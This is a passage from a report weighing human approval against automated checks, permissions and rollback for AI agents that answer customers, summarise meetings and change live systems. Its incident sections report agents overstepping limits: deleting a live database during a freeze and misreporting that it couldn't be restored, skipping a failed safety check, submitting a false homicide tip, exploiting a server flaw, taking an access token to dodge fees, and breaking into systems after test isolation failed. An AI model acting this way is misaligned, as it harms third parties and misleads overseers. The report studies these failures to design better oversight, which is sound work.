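Moffatt's question about a bereavement fare would have set off the third trigger. The handover would have helped only if the person who took over had looked up the rule on late applications, so a handover should include the customer's question and a link to the current policy.

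Alibaba's results are a good argument for handing chats to staff early. When the software handed over a chat only after detecting frustration, the staff who took over replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Some of those chats would probably have gone badly anyway, because the customers were already upset. Supervisors who stepped in before the software triggered a handover got better results. A firm could copy this by handing over a chat the first time a customer rephrases a question, instead of waiting for angry words.

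The person who takes over also needs the power to fix the problem. An article from Harvard describes research in which AI help barely improved the mood of customers who complained repeatedly, because a better message couldn't solve the faults behind their complaints, such as recurring delivery problems.

Automatic handover will miss some cases. Suppose 100 of the brokerage agent's 2,000 daily replies should go to a person. The software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 1,900, which is 95. Staff then handle 185 conversations, which at ten minutes each takes about 31 hours a day, compared with 100 hours for reviewing every reply. But ten clients a day who need a person don't get one. Vulnerable clients are especially easy to miss because many won't mention their situation, so the chat window should always show a way to reach someone.

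### What a sample of replies can show

The firm can check how well its other safeguards work by reading a sample of replies after they are sent. The arithmetic is the same as for the operations agent's error-free deletions. If reviewers read 299 randomly chosen replies and find no errors, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). If they find one error, they must read 473 replies in total to make the same claim.

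An error rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 20 wrong replies a day at the brokerage. If reviewers catch only 60 per cent of the errors they read, finding none in 299 replies supports only an error rate below about 1.7 per cent, and the firm would need 498 such replies to support a rate below 1 per cent. To catch more errors, reviewers should see the whole conversation, the client's records and the tool log, since some of the failures in the tests did not show in the reply.

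Random sampling is especially poor at finding rare, severe errors. Suppose the agent sends 40,000 replies a month and four of them wrongly tell clients that a withdrawal is free of tax. A random sample of 299 has a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. If the firm knows which 800 replies concern tax, it can draw the 299 from those, and the chance rises to 85 per cent for the same amount of work. A reviewer who read all 800 would see all four errors, but this would take 40 hours at three minutes a reply.

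High-risk topics therefore need their own samples. The firm should still take a smaller random sample of the other replies, because it won't always know in advance which topics are dangerous, and the software that labels replies by topic will make mistakes.

Checking a sample of sent replies can't protect a client who has already received a wrong answer. It helps that client only if the firm then searches its logs for similar errors and contacts everyone who received one.

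### Which replies can go out unapproved

Sending without approval is easiest to justify when a reply gives facts that software can check against a record, such as a balance, a fee or the status of an order, and the client has proved their identity. There is also a good case for it when a reply uses approved wording to answer a common question that doesn't depend on the client's circumstances, or is a simple message such as an acknowledgement. An approver adds little to these replies that a lookup can't do more reliably. Alibaba's trial gives some support for this, because letting AI answer standard issues didn't noticeably increase repeat contacts, though customers liked the service less.

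The evidence doesn't support letting an agent tell a client how tax rules apply to a withdrawal, recommend an investment or refuse a claim without human review. These answers often require combining several rules with facts about the client, which agents do badly in tests, and the client may be unable to undo the result. For the hardest answers, having a qualified person write the reply may be safer than having them approve a draft, because experts in other fields have often accepted a model's convincing mistakes.

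Some replies fall between these, explaining an ordinary policy in the agent's own words, such as which documents a client needs to change the name on an account. It isn't known whether approval makes such replies more accurate than automated checks do. A firm could test this by randomly assigning these questions to two groups. Staff would approve each draft in one group, while in the other the same model's replies would go out after automated checks, with handover rules and sampling in place. Experts who didn't know which group a reply came from would grade it against the client's records, and the firm would correct any mistakes at once. It would also record the cost, the delay and any harm discovered over the following months.

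If approval cut the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, about 2,300 replies in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop in severe errors from 2 to 1 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 replies in each group, or 235 days of the brokerage agent's entire output, so several firms would probably have to pool their results.

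## Whether meeting summaries are as harmless as they look

Summaries of internal meetings are the standard example of work an agent can do with little supervision. IMDA lists them as a lower-risk use, and the meeting agent scored lowest of the three examples under Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula. In the earlier cost model, checking a summary cost more than it saved.

The case for light oversight is that attendees heard the discussion and can spot mistakes, the summary is only a draft, the agent doesn't carry out anything the summary mentions, and a correction takes one short email. Agenteous' *Meeting Assistant* describes a product built on similar reasoning. The product creates a task only when a person ticks a box, but it writes the meeting record and customer notes automatically "because they are internal captures".

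### How accurate the summaries are

Engineers at Cisco, which sells the Webex video-meeting service, tested AI summaries of 114 meetings, 22 of them internal to a company (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*). Three OpenAI models wrote the summaries, and two AI judges compared every claim in each one with a reference list of the meeting's points and decisions. People had reviewed and corrected the lists for the internal meetings.

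For those 22 meetings, the judges accepted 70 to 72 per cent of the claims in the summaries, which covered 84 to 96 per cent of the reference points. Later, the judges accepted 75 per cent of the claims from a newer model, GPT-5.4, whose summaries covered 92 per cent of the reference points.

The accuracy figures are probably too harsh, because a true detail that is missing from the reference list counts as an error. When another AI judge rated each summary as a whole, the scores for the internal meetings were 92 to 98 per cent. Across all 114 meetings, only about 1 per cent of the rejected claims contradicted the reference list, while about 90 per cent added details that the list didn't support. Most of those additions came from White House press briefings in the sample.

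Asking for fuller summaries doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1, which wrote the fullest ones, missed about one reference point per meeting, but the judges rejected 18 of its claims. GPT-4.1 mini missed about five points per meeting, and the judges rejected 12 of its claims. Poor sound adds to the errors. In one month of Webex data, Zhong and colleagues flagged 254 of 2,178 meetings (12 per cent) for noisy, low-quality transcripts.

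Medical "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, do similar work to meeting summarisers. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. In 31 per cent of the notes, the reviewers failed to refute at least one error. Two clinicians checked samples and upheld 32 of 33 errors.

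Some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination that couldn't have happened. In one consultation, the clinician explicitly withdrew a treatment, but two products recorded it as given. A meeting agent could similarly record a decision that the group reversed five minutes later.

The error rate also depended heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues could find errors in from 28 to 97 per cent of a sample of notes by changing the standard. A vendor's claim that its summaries are "95 per cent accurate" therefore means little unless the vendor explains how it counted errors.

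### What NatWest learned from its advisers' edits

*AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in daily use at the British bank NatWest that summarises about 12,000 customer conversations a month for more than 300 advisers. An adviser reviews each summary before it goes into the customer's record. The bank estimates that the system saves an average of 15 minutes per call, because advisers no longer write their own notes.

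In a pilot with ten advisers, the bank found that the advisers couldn't consistently give explicit feedback on every summary, so it tracked their edits instead. The results below cover more than 300 summaries over two weeks.

| What the adviser did | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| Changed nothing | 89% |
| Made minor edits, such as fixing grammar or adding context | 8.5% |
| Corrected fewer than five words | 1.5% |
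| Rewrote sentences containing key information | 1% |

The pilot also showed that short conversations led to worse summaries with more invented details. The bank now skips calls that last less than three minutes or contain fewer than 50 words.

Tracking edits takes none of the advisers' time, but, as with Alibaba's drafts, an adviser may leave a summary unedited because they haven't read it. If the 1 per cent rate holds for all 12,000 conversations, advisers rewrite key information in about 120 summaries a month. If they notice only 60 per cent of such errors, another 80 summaries go into customers' records uncorrected.

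People can miss errors even about their own meetings. In a small study, *Are We On Track?* (2025), researchers displayed AI-generated goals during meetings. Participants often accepted the goals without examining them, and six initially believed the goals matched what they wanted from the meeting. A written summary gives people who read it more time to think.

These error rates don't show whether review is worthwhile. With the earlier figures of $20 per error and a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors, a $2 review pays for itself once more than 12.5 per cent of summaries contain an error. NatWest's 1 per cent is far below that and the scribes' 31 per cent is far above it, but the two rates measure different things. Many of the scribes' errors would cost much less than $20 in a routine meeting, while NatWest's figure leaves out errors that nobody corrected.

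The cost of an error may matter more. At the 5 per cent error rate assumed earlier, review pays for itself once the average error costs more than $50. A wrong note about who will update a spreadsheet is unlikely to cost that much, but one about a client's savings easily could.

### Sensitive content

An accurate summary can also do harm if it reaches the wrong person. Managers discuss illness and dismissals, finance teams discuss unannounced results, and executives ask lawyers for advice. Gupta and colleagues print a sample summary that mentions a client's request for a higher credit-card limit and, a few lines later, records that her husband has cancer.

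Confidentiality labels don't always keep material away from an AI assistant. In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was drawing on emails marked confidential, despite rules that should have excluded them. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error let the assistant pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson said the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

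That limited the harm, because the user had written the affected emails. The meeting agent, by contrast, looks up earlier notes and sends its draft to everyone on the attendee list. A similar fault could send confidential notes to people with no right to read them. The firm should limit the agent to notes that every recipient is allowed to see.

### Recording without valid consent

If a firm had no right to record a meeting, reviewing the summary doesn't fix that. US federal law generally allows a recording if one participant consents, while California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Even under the federal law, one person's consent isn't enough if the recording is made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong (Bleicher and Landis, 2026, *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*).

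The leading lawsuit is against Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings to record and transcribe them. NHPR's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025) reported that the software typically asks the meeting's host for permission but doesn't by default ask everyone else. The plaintiffs say that Otter recorded them without valid consent and used the recordings to train its models. Otter argues that it merely provides a service at the host's direction.

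In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims against Otter.ai to proceed under federal and California wiretapping law and Illinois biometric data law. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but let the plaintiffs revise them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

The judge decided only that the allegations against Otter were plausible enough for the case to continue, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper.

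Other lawsuits involve different designs. Granola was sued in July. It captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no bot appears among the participants. Users can turn on notices to the other people in the meeting, but the plaintiff objects that these are optional. Google won the first round of a case about its Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint.

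European rules may be stricter. PropertyCasualty360's *The notetakers are ready to start the meeting* (2026) suggests that one participant probably can't authorise a recording for everyone else. In Germany and France, a firm may also need to consult its works council, which represents employees, before it introduces a notetaker.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends telling all participants about the notetaker and getting their affirmative consent. Participants have to agree before the agent starts recording, and anyone who joins late has to agree too. Asking takes a few seconds, and software can enforce the requirement by keeping recording off until everyone has agreed.

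### When a draft becomes a record

A meeting summary can become evidence even if it is called a draft. Foley & Lardner's *How Legal and Compliance Can Shape Governance, Retention, and Risk Mitigation* warns that recordings, transcripts and AI summaries may count as official business records. A firm may have to keep them for years because of a lawsuit or investigation, and the other side can ask for them. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* points out that AI transcripts preserve jokes and remarks that the speaker quickly corrected, which a person writing minutes usually leaves out.

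One meeting can also produce conflicting accounts. The official minutes might say that directors "discussed" closing a factory, while the agent's summary says they "agreed" to close it. White & Case's *When every word is recorded* warns that opponents or regulators may rely on whichever version is more detailed. Once a dispute has begun, deleting the faulty summary could look like destroying evidence, so it is safer to keep it and attach a dated correction.

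Legal privilege generally lets a client keep confidential discussions with a lawyer out of court, but sharing them with outsiders can forfeit that protection. Many notetakers store conversations on the vendor's systems, and some vendors reserve the right to train models on them. Foley & Lardner would therefore ban AI recording in meetings with lawyers. White & Case would allow it if the firm has confirmed that the platform protects privilege. The stricter rule is easier to follow, and a lawyer can take notes instead.

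### What happens after the summary goes out

A summary is riskier when the people using it weren't at the meeting. If the agent records a rejected idea as agreed, neither an absent colleague nor another agent can tell. ClickUp's *Meeting Minutes Summarizer Agent* can create tasks from the action items automatically or flag the items so that a person can create the tasks.

Suppose the meeting agent wrongly records a decision to cancel a supplier's contract. An attendee who reads the draft can delete the line. If a purchasing agent instead receives the line as a task and sends the cancellation, the firm may have to negotiate to get the contract back. The meeting agent has no authority over contracts, but another agent has treated its mistake as an instruction.

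Sending the summary only to people on the attendee list isn't always safe. Lindsay Waninger, an environmental scientist in New Jersey, lost her job during a video call in February 2025. According to The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker* (2026), she alleges that the managers kept talking after she left, and that the notetaker Fireflies.ai later emailed her a link to the transcript. She says it shows a manager hoping to replace her with "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for gender discrimination in August 2026. No court has ruled on her allegations, and FordHarrison's *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI* (2026) notes that the transcript may not be admissible.

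Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) observes that the notetaker did what it had been configured to do. A more accurate model wouldn't have helped. The employer could have avoided the disclosure by turning off automatic sharing or ending the recording when Waninger left, though neither step would have made the alleged remark lawful or fair to her.

### One agent at three meetings

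Suppose a firm uses one meeting agent, with the same tools and autonomy, for short daily meetings where a team says what it is working on, for board meetings and for a financial adviser's meetings with clients.

| Meeting | What raises the consequence | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Team stand-up | Nothing, if the discussion stays on routine work | Automatic sending to attendees, with a monthly sample check |
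| Board meeting | The minutes are an official record and may cover secret plans or legal advice | Approval by the company secretary before anyone else sees the draft |
| Client meeting | The firm uses the notes later to judge which investments suit the client | Approval by the adviser before the notes enter the client's record |

Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula would separate these uses only if the owner gave them different impact ratings.

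The original case for light oversight holds for the stand-up. Microsoft's *Decide which parts of your team's project update to automate* recommends that a person give an agent-drafted project update a final check before sharing it. That is sensible when the update goes to other departments but excessive for notes that only the attendees receive. The firm can let the agent suggest tasks and have a person accept each one. Someone who was at the meeting should also check a few summaries a month so that the firm can estimate the agent's error rate.

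A summary of a board meeting needs prior approval because of the document's status. White & Case suggests that high-risk meetings may call for manual minutes only. If the company uses the agent, the company secretary should turn it off during legal advice and take separate notes to compare with the draft. Without those notes, the secretary can check the draft only from memory. Directors usually approve the minutes at their next meeting, but that may be weeks later, after managers have acted on a decision the board never made.

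When an agent summarises a client meeting, the main danger is that someone will later rely on a faulty record. A suitability record sets out the client's finances, goals and tolerance for losses. Suppose a client says she could accept a 20 per cent loss, then remembers that she needs the money for a house in two years. If the agent records only the first statement, another adviser could recommend an unsuitable fund months later. Checking the firm's messages to clients wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a message could match the faulty record.

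The adviser should therefore approve the notes the same day, while the conversation is fresh. At NatWest, 82 per cent of calls last 15 minutes or less, and summaries of those calls are meant to be 100 to 150 words. An adviser reading 240 words a minute can read one in under 40 seconds, though checking a doubtful detail takes longer.

Software can help check names, dates and amounts. NatWest's checker compares those in the summary with the transcript, then tests whether the transcript supports any sentence containing a mismatch. In a small test of 76 labelled examples, it caught all six with invented content and wrongly flagged one other. But a checker that starts from what the summary contains won't detect that the house purchase is missing. The firm could also send the client a short list of the facts it recorded and ask her to confirm them.

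Gupta and colleagues say that NatWest doesn't use its summaries for decisions or product recommendations. But the summaries cover the client's risk tolerance, and advisers can read them in the customer record. To keep such a limit, a bank has to enforce it when an adviser makes a recommendation, for instance by requiring the adviser to reconfirm the client's circumstances.

### When light oversight is enough

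"Internal" describes only who receives a summary, so an internal summary can still do serious harm. For example, a client can lose her savings because of a note that only her adviser reads.

Light oversight is reasonable when everyone has agreed to the recording, the discussion is routine, only the attendees receive the summary, and a person must accept any task before work starts. The firm should also use a separate process for making formal records, and it should delete routine summaries on a fixed schedule unless it has a legal duty to keep them. If managers start using stand-up notes in performance reviews, the firm needs to classify that as a new use.

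Software can find many of the exceptions before a meeting begins. If the invitation includes a lawyer, someone from human resources or an outside email address, the notetaker can stay off until the organiser chooses the right level of oversight. This check won't catch a stand-up that turns into a conversation about a colleague's illness. Any participant should be able to stop the recording, and a ten-minute delay before the agent sends its draft would give them time to remove anything already recorded.

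## How much oversight agents that change live systems need

An attendee who spots a wrong line in a meeting summary can often delete it before anyone acts on it. A mistake by the operations agent may take effect before anyone can correct it, and it can affect every customer of the service.

Long before AI agents, software teams developed ways to limit what a change can damage and to undo it quickly, because human engineers also delete the wrong things. The main disagreement is whether those methods protect customers better than requiring a person to approve each change.

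### Failures on live systems

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform writes and runs software from plain-language requests. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes. The agent could write to the live data, so Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was the only check. The agent also reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin got it back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically.

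A failure at Amazon is more disputed. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The outage mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

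*Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) explains that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off a change. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than expected. Amazon called the cause "user error, specifically misconfigured access controls" and said it was a coincidence that an AI tool was involved, since any developer tool or manual action could have done the same. Gizmodo replied that although a person could have made the mistake, an AI agent made it in this case.

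Both sides accept that the permissions were wrong. Amazon is probably right that fixing them would have prevented the outage, but the agent still matters, because an engineer with too much access might go for years without deleting anything important. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, argues that Amazon gave an agent a human's permissions in a system that relied on a colleague asking "are you sure?" to catch human mistakes.

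The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were due to discuss the incidents. Amazon says only one of them involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

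Ordinary requests can also lead to smaller failures. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its coding agent's misbehaviour. In one case, the agent tried to change the structure of a production database. In another, a user asked it to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of the code), and it deleted branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In a third, a release failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic describes these as an agent taking initiative that the user didn't intend.

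### Internal work that reached the police

An agent can also change live systems that belong to someone else. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several cases in which Claude models did this during the company's own tests and research.

In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty.

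Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account of the checks. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. If the software had blocked every type of action that nobody had approved, as IMDA recommends, the tip would not have gone out.

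Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them, and that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Investigators lost no time on the tip only because the website's filter had caught it.

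In other cases, models worked around obstacles. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis, so it exploited a flaw in another program on the site to run commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls this pattern "persistence" and says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

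More serious incidents had already occurred during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The tests relied on that isolation for safety, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet, and nobody had noticed. One incident from January came to light only in August.

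After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built software that blocked all the described cases in tests. Restricting what the agents could reach makes sense for automated tests that run in volumes no approver could follow. Anthropic acknowledged that training the models to behave better isn't yet enough by itself.

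### Controls that software teams already use

A separate test copy of the live system lets an agent try a change without harming customers. The reviewer can see what the change did instead of predicting its effect from the code. This works only if the agent's password for the test copy doesn't also work on the live system. Test copies also tend to be smaller. A command that takes a second on 10,000 test records might lock a live table of 50 million for an hour, so someone still has to consider how the change will run on the full data.

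Version control records every edit to the code and lets the team restore any earlier version. A person can therefore review the finished set of edits before it joins the main copy, instead of approving each one as the agent makes it. For this reason, Anthropic's automated approval feature lets the agent edit files inside a project unchecked. But version control can't undo deleting customer records or sending an email, so those actions need a different safeguard.

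Many teams also stop whoever writes a change from approving it. Applying this rule to an agent requires giving it a separate identity with its own permissions. If the agent works under an engineer's account, the system can't tell its changes from the engineer's and may let it approve its own work. The engineer who asked for a change can review the agent's work, but may share its mistaken idea of what the change should do, so a second engineer is a better reviewer for risky changes. Automated reviewers may be enough for routine changes, since the share of changes later undone didn't rise as human review fell at the company that He and colleagues studied.

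A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first, perhaps 1 per cent, and extends it to others only if nothing breaks. Automatic rollback restores the old version when software detects a problem, such as a jump in failed payments. Together they can replace much of the reviewer's work in predicting obvious faults, but they are weaker against rare ones. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a first stage of 5,000 users has only a 39 per cent chance of including anyone affected (1 − 0.9999^5,000). Rollback also doesn't repair data. If a faulty version writes wrong balances for ten minutes, they remain wrong after the old version is restored, so changes that write to customer records still need careful review.

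Backups protect data, but only up to the last copy. If a nightly backup runs at midnight and the agent deletes a table at six in the evening, the firm loses 18 hours of entries unless it also keeps a log of changes that it can replay. Teams should practise restoring the data, because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or take far longer to load than expected. The agent also shouldn't have access to the backups, or one mistaken command could delete them along with the database.

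These measures all apply least privilege, the long-established security principle of giving a program only the access it needs. IMDA advises, for example, against giving write permission to an agent that only needs to read a sensitive database. Rajah & Tann point out that GovTech similarly limited the damage its coding assistants could do by restricting them to low-risk systems at first.

### What CodeBuddy asks a person to approve

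Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can plan, write, test and release software. Its default settings, which IMDA published as a case study, depend on the type of action.

| Action | Default in CodeBuddy |
|---|---|
| Read files or list folders | No approval |
| Edit a file | Approval, which lasts for that session |
| Run a command | Approval, which can last permanently for that project or command |
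| Fetch something from the web | Approval |
| Use an outside tool | Rules that allow, ask or refuse, plus a trust check when connecting a new tool server |

Users and organisations can change the default for each project. Tencent suggests looser settings for an internal documentation site or a prototype with no live passwords, and stricter ones for projects that can reach production systems, secrets or sensitive data.

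The defaults for reading are sensible, but the permanent approval of commands is surprising. Commands are usually more dangerous than file edits, yet approval to edit a file expires sooner. Suppose an engineer permanently approves a command that clears a test database, and a colleague later changes a setting so that the same command clears the live one. The text of the command hasn't changed, so the old approval may still cover it.

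Tencent addresses this with a monitor that can require new approval when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has approved it before. In its example, a user has approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file. The monitor can catch the change because the command's text is different. For the database, the firm would need to check the command's target as well as its wording.

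Before running a backup command, CodeBuddy tells the user in plain language that it will copy and compress the database, where it will save the file, and that it won't modify the original. This is useful to someone who can't read the command. But if the agent is wrong about which database it is connected to, its explanation may repeat the mistake. The approval screen should therefore include facts supplied by ordinary software rather than the agent, such as the name of the database and the number of records the command would change.

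### Stopping an agent mid-task

According to an October 2026 report in The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that companies should treat advanced AI models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

The power to stop an agent is a good minimum requirement, especially for work that takes hours. If an agent is moving customers to a new system one at a time and the first ten complain, an engineer can stop it before it reaches the rest. It is much less useful for very fast commands, and useless when nobody is watching. Someone at Anthropic could presumably have ended the test that produced the police tip, but nobody discovered the tip for 72 days.

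Teams can design tasks so that people have time to stop them. An agent that has to delete 50,000 records could work in batches of 500, with a ten-second pause between batches. The job would take about 17 minutes instead of a few seconds, and an engineer who noticed a problem after two minutes could save almost 90 per cent of the records.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage. If it has taken money from one account and not yet added it to another, the halt leaves the books wrong. Databases can group such steps into a "transaction", which takes effect completely or not at all, and the stop button should not leave a transaction partly done. The stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by cancelling its password. Software can also trigger the stop. For example, Anthropic's automated approval feature halts the agent and calls for a person after blocking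 three actions in a row or 20 in total, and ends the session if no person is available.

### One agent, three changes

Suppose the operations agent works for an online shop with 500,000 customers and 6,000 orders an hour. In one day it corrects a spelling mistake on a help page, changes the setting that controls where the shop sends payments, and deletes 1,200 duplicate customer records.

The figures below are invented. They use the earlier cost model, in which one production change in 200 is wrong, a reviewer catches half the errors, and each review costs $50. The model's average loss of $200,000 per error is far too high for a spelling correction and too low for a database deletion, so the table gives each change its own loss.

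| Change | Reversibility | Customers affected if wrong | Loss if wrong | Saving per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text correction | Complete, within a minute | A few hundred readers | $100 | $0.25 |
| Payment setting, released to everyone | Setting in minutes, lost orders never | Up to 500,000 | $120,000 | $300 |
| Payment setting, staged release | Same | Up to 5,000 | $300 | $0.75 |
| Record deletion | Partial, from last night's backup | Up to 500,000 | $5 million | $12,500 |

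The text correction needs only automated checks for spelling and broken links, with a person reading a sample later, unless it changes text that customers rely on. A change to a stated fee or refund deadline is in effect a message to every customer, so it should get the same checks as any other reply on that subject.

The payment setting is only one line, but a mistake in it would stop every order. If the agent releases the change to everyone and staff take 20 minutes to notice and reverse it, 2,000 orders fail, which costs $120,000 at $60 an order. The $50 approval is then well worth it. If the change first reaches 1 per cent of customers and software reverses it after five minutes, about five orders fail, at a cost of $300, and approval is no longer worth its cost. An approver who catches half of the errors would halve the expected loss, while the staged release and automatic reversal together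 cut it by 99.75 per cent.

The shop should still require approval for settings that it can't release in stages or that affect security. A setting that exposes customer data to 1 per cent of customers for five minutes may do harm that rollback can't undo.

The deletion needs the most oversight. The most likely serious error is a badly written condition that matches 480,000 records instead of 1,200. Software can catch this without relying on anyone's attention by counting the matches first and refusing any deletion above, say, 2,000 records. An engineer other than the one who requested the work should then check the count and a sample of the records before approving the deletion.

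The shop can also make deletions reversible for 30 days by allowing the agent only to hide records, which a separate program outside the agent's control later removes permanently. If wrongly hidden accounts cost the shop $20,000 before someone restores them, an approval would save an average of $50, the same as it costs. Requiring approval for each deletion would then no longer be clearly worthwhile. The delay must fit within any deadline that privacy law sets for erasing records.

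### Whether limits do more than approval

The incidents partly support both sides. Someone who had just ordered a freeze would surely have refused a request to delete the database, and Amazon's usual rule of two sign-offs might well have stopped Kiro. Anyone reading the false tip before it was submitted would have seen that the model had witnessed nothing.

But an approval rule works only if the agent's permissions prevent it from acting without approval. Amazon's rule failed because its agent, Kiro, had access that let it act without asking. An agent that can't delete the live environment has to ask someone who can. Even if Kiro had asked, the engineer might have approved, because deleting and recreating an environment is routine for a test copy. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

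Limits on what the agents could do would also have worked where human approval was unrealistic. Nobody could sensibly read every action in an automated test that visits random web pages, but software could have blocked all form submissions. A separate test database would have protected Lemkin's data whether or not anyone was watching.

Limits can also fail without anyone noticing. The engineers running the cybersecurity tests believed the models had no internet access. A person approving each action might have noticed a real company's address, but nothing showed that the barrier was missing. Teams therefore need to check that their limits work, for example by having a script try to reach the internet or the live database from inside the agent's environment before each run. If the attempt succeeds, the run shouldn't start.

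Fast recovery is a useful backstop, but it isn't always possible. Restoring Lemkin's database undid most of the harm. Amazon's customers, however, waited 13 hours, long enough to matter to a business that depends on the system, and the police tip couldn't be recalled once it was submitted.

On this evidence, a firm should restrict the agent's permissions first, then make the remaining changes easy to reverse, and require prior approval only for those that could do lasting damage. Those changes still need approval because someone has to be able to delete records, and limits that allow a correct deletion also allow a mistaken one of the same size.

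### The incident data that is missing

These cases are weak evidence for comparing the controls because nearly all of them are failures. News stories rarely cover a bad command that an approver refused or a permission blocked. It is also unclear how often agents change live systems without trouble.

Anthropic published how many records it searched in its September investigation, which companies rarely do. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. These figures don't give a meaningful failure rate, because most of the transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. The search may also have missed incidents, since an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts found only three of the four.

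A useful comparison would need the number of changes of each type, the controls applied to each, and the number of proposals a person or a program blocked. For every failure, it would also need the number of customers affected and the times until someone noticed and until service returned. Firms could then see whether approval reduces failures among similar changes, instead of comparing risky changes that need approval with safe ones that don't.

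A trial would be more convincing. Firms could randomly assign reversible changes either to prior approval or to staged release with automatic rollback, and measure the harm to customers. If one method halved the share of faulty changes that reached every customer, from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, about 9,400 changes in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 200 changes a month, one firm would need almost eight years, but 50 similar firms together could finish in two months.

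Disasters are much harder to study this way. To detect a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the same 50 firms would again need about eight years. Shared reports of incidents and near misses are a more realistic source of evidence about disasters, as long as firms describe what happened in enough detail. The dispute over Kiro shows why a label such as "AI error" or "user error" isn't enough. Whichever label Amazon preferred, a report would be useful to other firms if it recorded whose permissions the agent was using, which approvals applied and why they didn't stop the command.
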